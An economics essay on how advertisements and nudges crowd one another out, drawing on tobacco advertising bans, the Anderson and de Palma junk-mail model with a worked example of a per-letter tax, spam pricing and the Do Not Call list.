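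Rivals' advertising sometimes helps a brand. Eric Anderson and Duncan Simester (2013) ran a large randomised field experiment with a retailer of clothing, furnishings and sporting goods, and found that competitors' advertisements increased the retailer's sales to a substantial group of customers. Bonfrer, Braun and Danaher (2019), in *Time-Varying Effectiveness of Competitive Advertising*, note that several other studies have found such gains and examine how common they are among mature packaged goods. An advertisement may remind people that they need a product without determining which brand they buy. According to *Advertising Timing*, researchers disagree about whether a company should advertise at the same time as its competitors or when they are silent.

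The senders of nudges usually aren't rivals. A bank that reminds people to save and a clinic that reminds them about a vaccine can compete for attention, but neither takes the other's customers. Most of the advertising evidence comes from rival brands, so it probably overstates how much unrelated nudges would interfere with one another.

National figures also illustrate how people can respond less to each message without responding less overall. Bonfrer and colleagues cite an industry index of advertising awareness, set at 100 for Britain. The index was 150 in Denmark, where people saw about 80 television advertisements a week, and 50 in Italy, where they saw about 300. If the index measures awareness per advertisement, total awareness was still 25% higher in Italy (300 × 50 compared with 80 × 150). The two countries differ in too many ways for this comparison to show what caused the gap.

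### What happened when advertisements disappeared

Elasticities measure what happens when a company advertises a little more or less. They can't show what would happen if all the advertising for a product stopped, as Korkames and colleagues acknowledge. Bans come closer to testing this. If advertising only moves customers between brands, a ban should leave total sales unchanged and save the companies money.

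The United States banned cigarette advertisements on radio and television from 2 January 1971. Cigarette consumption per adult had fallen in each of the previous three years, but it rose slightly over the next three. This seems to show that advertising only affected which brand people smoked.

The ban also removed most antismoking messages from the air. Since 1967, a federal rule had required stations to broadcast them if they showed cigarette advertisements. Tobacco companies moved their spending to magazines, newspapers and billboards, so smokers still saw plenty of advertising. The American ban therefore can't show what happens when people stop seeing cigarette advertising.

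Comparisons between countries help with this problem. Saffer and Chaloupka (2000), in *The Effect of Tobacco Advertising Bans on Tobacco Consumption*, compared 22 wealthy countries between 1970 and 1992. They found that comprehensive bans reduced smoking, while limited bans had little or no effect. Countries that adopt a comprehensive ban may also discourage smoking in other ways, so some of the difference may not be due to the ban.

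If the result is right, cigarette advertising persuaded people to smoke more in total. The result also fits the low elasticities. When people see a product advertised everywhere, adding or removing one campaign makes little difference, and if one medium is banned, ads in the others can still persuade them. Someone who looked only at the effect of one additional campaign could wrongly conclude that advertising as a whole had stopped working.

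### Why each sender sends too much

Anderson and de Palma deliberately left business stealing out of their model of junk mail. The senders in the model sell unrelated products and compete only for the household's attention, so it fits nudges better than the data on rival brands do.

The model lets some firms earn more than others from an opened letter, whereas every sender in the five-message example was equally effective, so we can use it to see which firms crowd out others. Suppose 100 firms could write to a household that opens 20 letters, and each letter costs 5 cents to send. The most profitable firm would make about $1 if the household opened its letter, the next a cent less, and so on down to almost nothing.

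Firms keep joining until the 80th, which only breaks even. Each letter then has a 25% chance of being opened. The 80th firm would make about 20 cents from an opened letter, so it expects to make 5 cents per letter sent, which is what sending one costs. But its letter also makes the household slightly less likely to open each of the others, which costs the other firms about 15 cents in total. The 80th firm has no reason to consider that loss. The household doesn't gain either, because it still opens only 20 letters.

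### Charging for each message

Now suppose the government adds a tax of 15 cents a letter, raising the price of sending to 20 cents:

| | No tax | 15-cent tax |
|---|---|---|
| Letters sent | 80 | 50 |
| Chance that the household opens a letter | 25% | 40% |
| Average profit from an opened letter | $0.60 | $0.75 |
| Firms' total profit before sending costs | $12.00 | $15.00 |
| Real cost of sending | $4.00 | $2.50 |
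| Tax paid | – | $7.50 |
| Left for the firms | $8.00 | $5.00 |
| Firms' profit plus tax revenue | $8.00 | $12.50 |

The 30 firms with the least to gain drop out, and the household is more likely to notice the remaining letters. The combined gain is $4.50, but the firms end up with less unless they get some of the tax back. In *Shouting to Be Heard in Advertising*, Anderson and de Palma found that when senders can send more to get noticed, a higher cost of sending can leave every sender better off.

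The example assumes that the household always opens 20 letters and cares equally about all of them. If the tax drives out the least useful letters, the household opens more than before and benefits as well.

A tax alone can't produce the best outcome, because the household stops opening letters when the next one no longer seems worth its time, without considering the profit the sender would have made. Ideally, senders would pay a tax and the household would receive a subsidy for reading, but Anderson and de Palma point out that a household could easily claim the subsidy without reading. Commercial media solve part of this problem by offering entertainment in exchange for attention. A television company that shows too many advertisements loses viewers, which gives it a reason to limit them, as Google did on phones.

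A tax on messages does harm when there is no congestion. If people would read every message they received and more, senders send too few because they ignore the benefit to the reader, and a subsidy would be better. A charge on all reminders could therefore help people whose inboxes are full but harm patients whose only text that week comes from their clinic.

A charge works best against senders who make very little from each message. Anderson and de Palma describe a network of hijacked computers that could send 10 billion spam e-mails a day at almost no cost. At the penny an e-mail that Bill Gates once suggested, that would cost

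10 billion × $0.01 = $100 million a day.

Somebody who sends 20 e-mails would pay 20 cents. Postal prices instead favored bulk senders when Anderson and de Palma wrote in 2008. A first-class letter in the United States cost 42 cents, but bulk mail could cost a charity as little as 13.1 cents an item and a company up to 10.3 cents more.

People can also refuse messages, as Americans do when they join the federal Do Not Call list to stop telemarketing. In the model, letting people opt out is better than banning the calls, because those who don't mind them can still receive them. But too many people opt out, since they consider only their own annoyance and not what the callers lose. The list can also lead to more calls for everyone else. If those who opt out were unlikely to buy anything, the remaining households become more profitable to call, and more firms call them.
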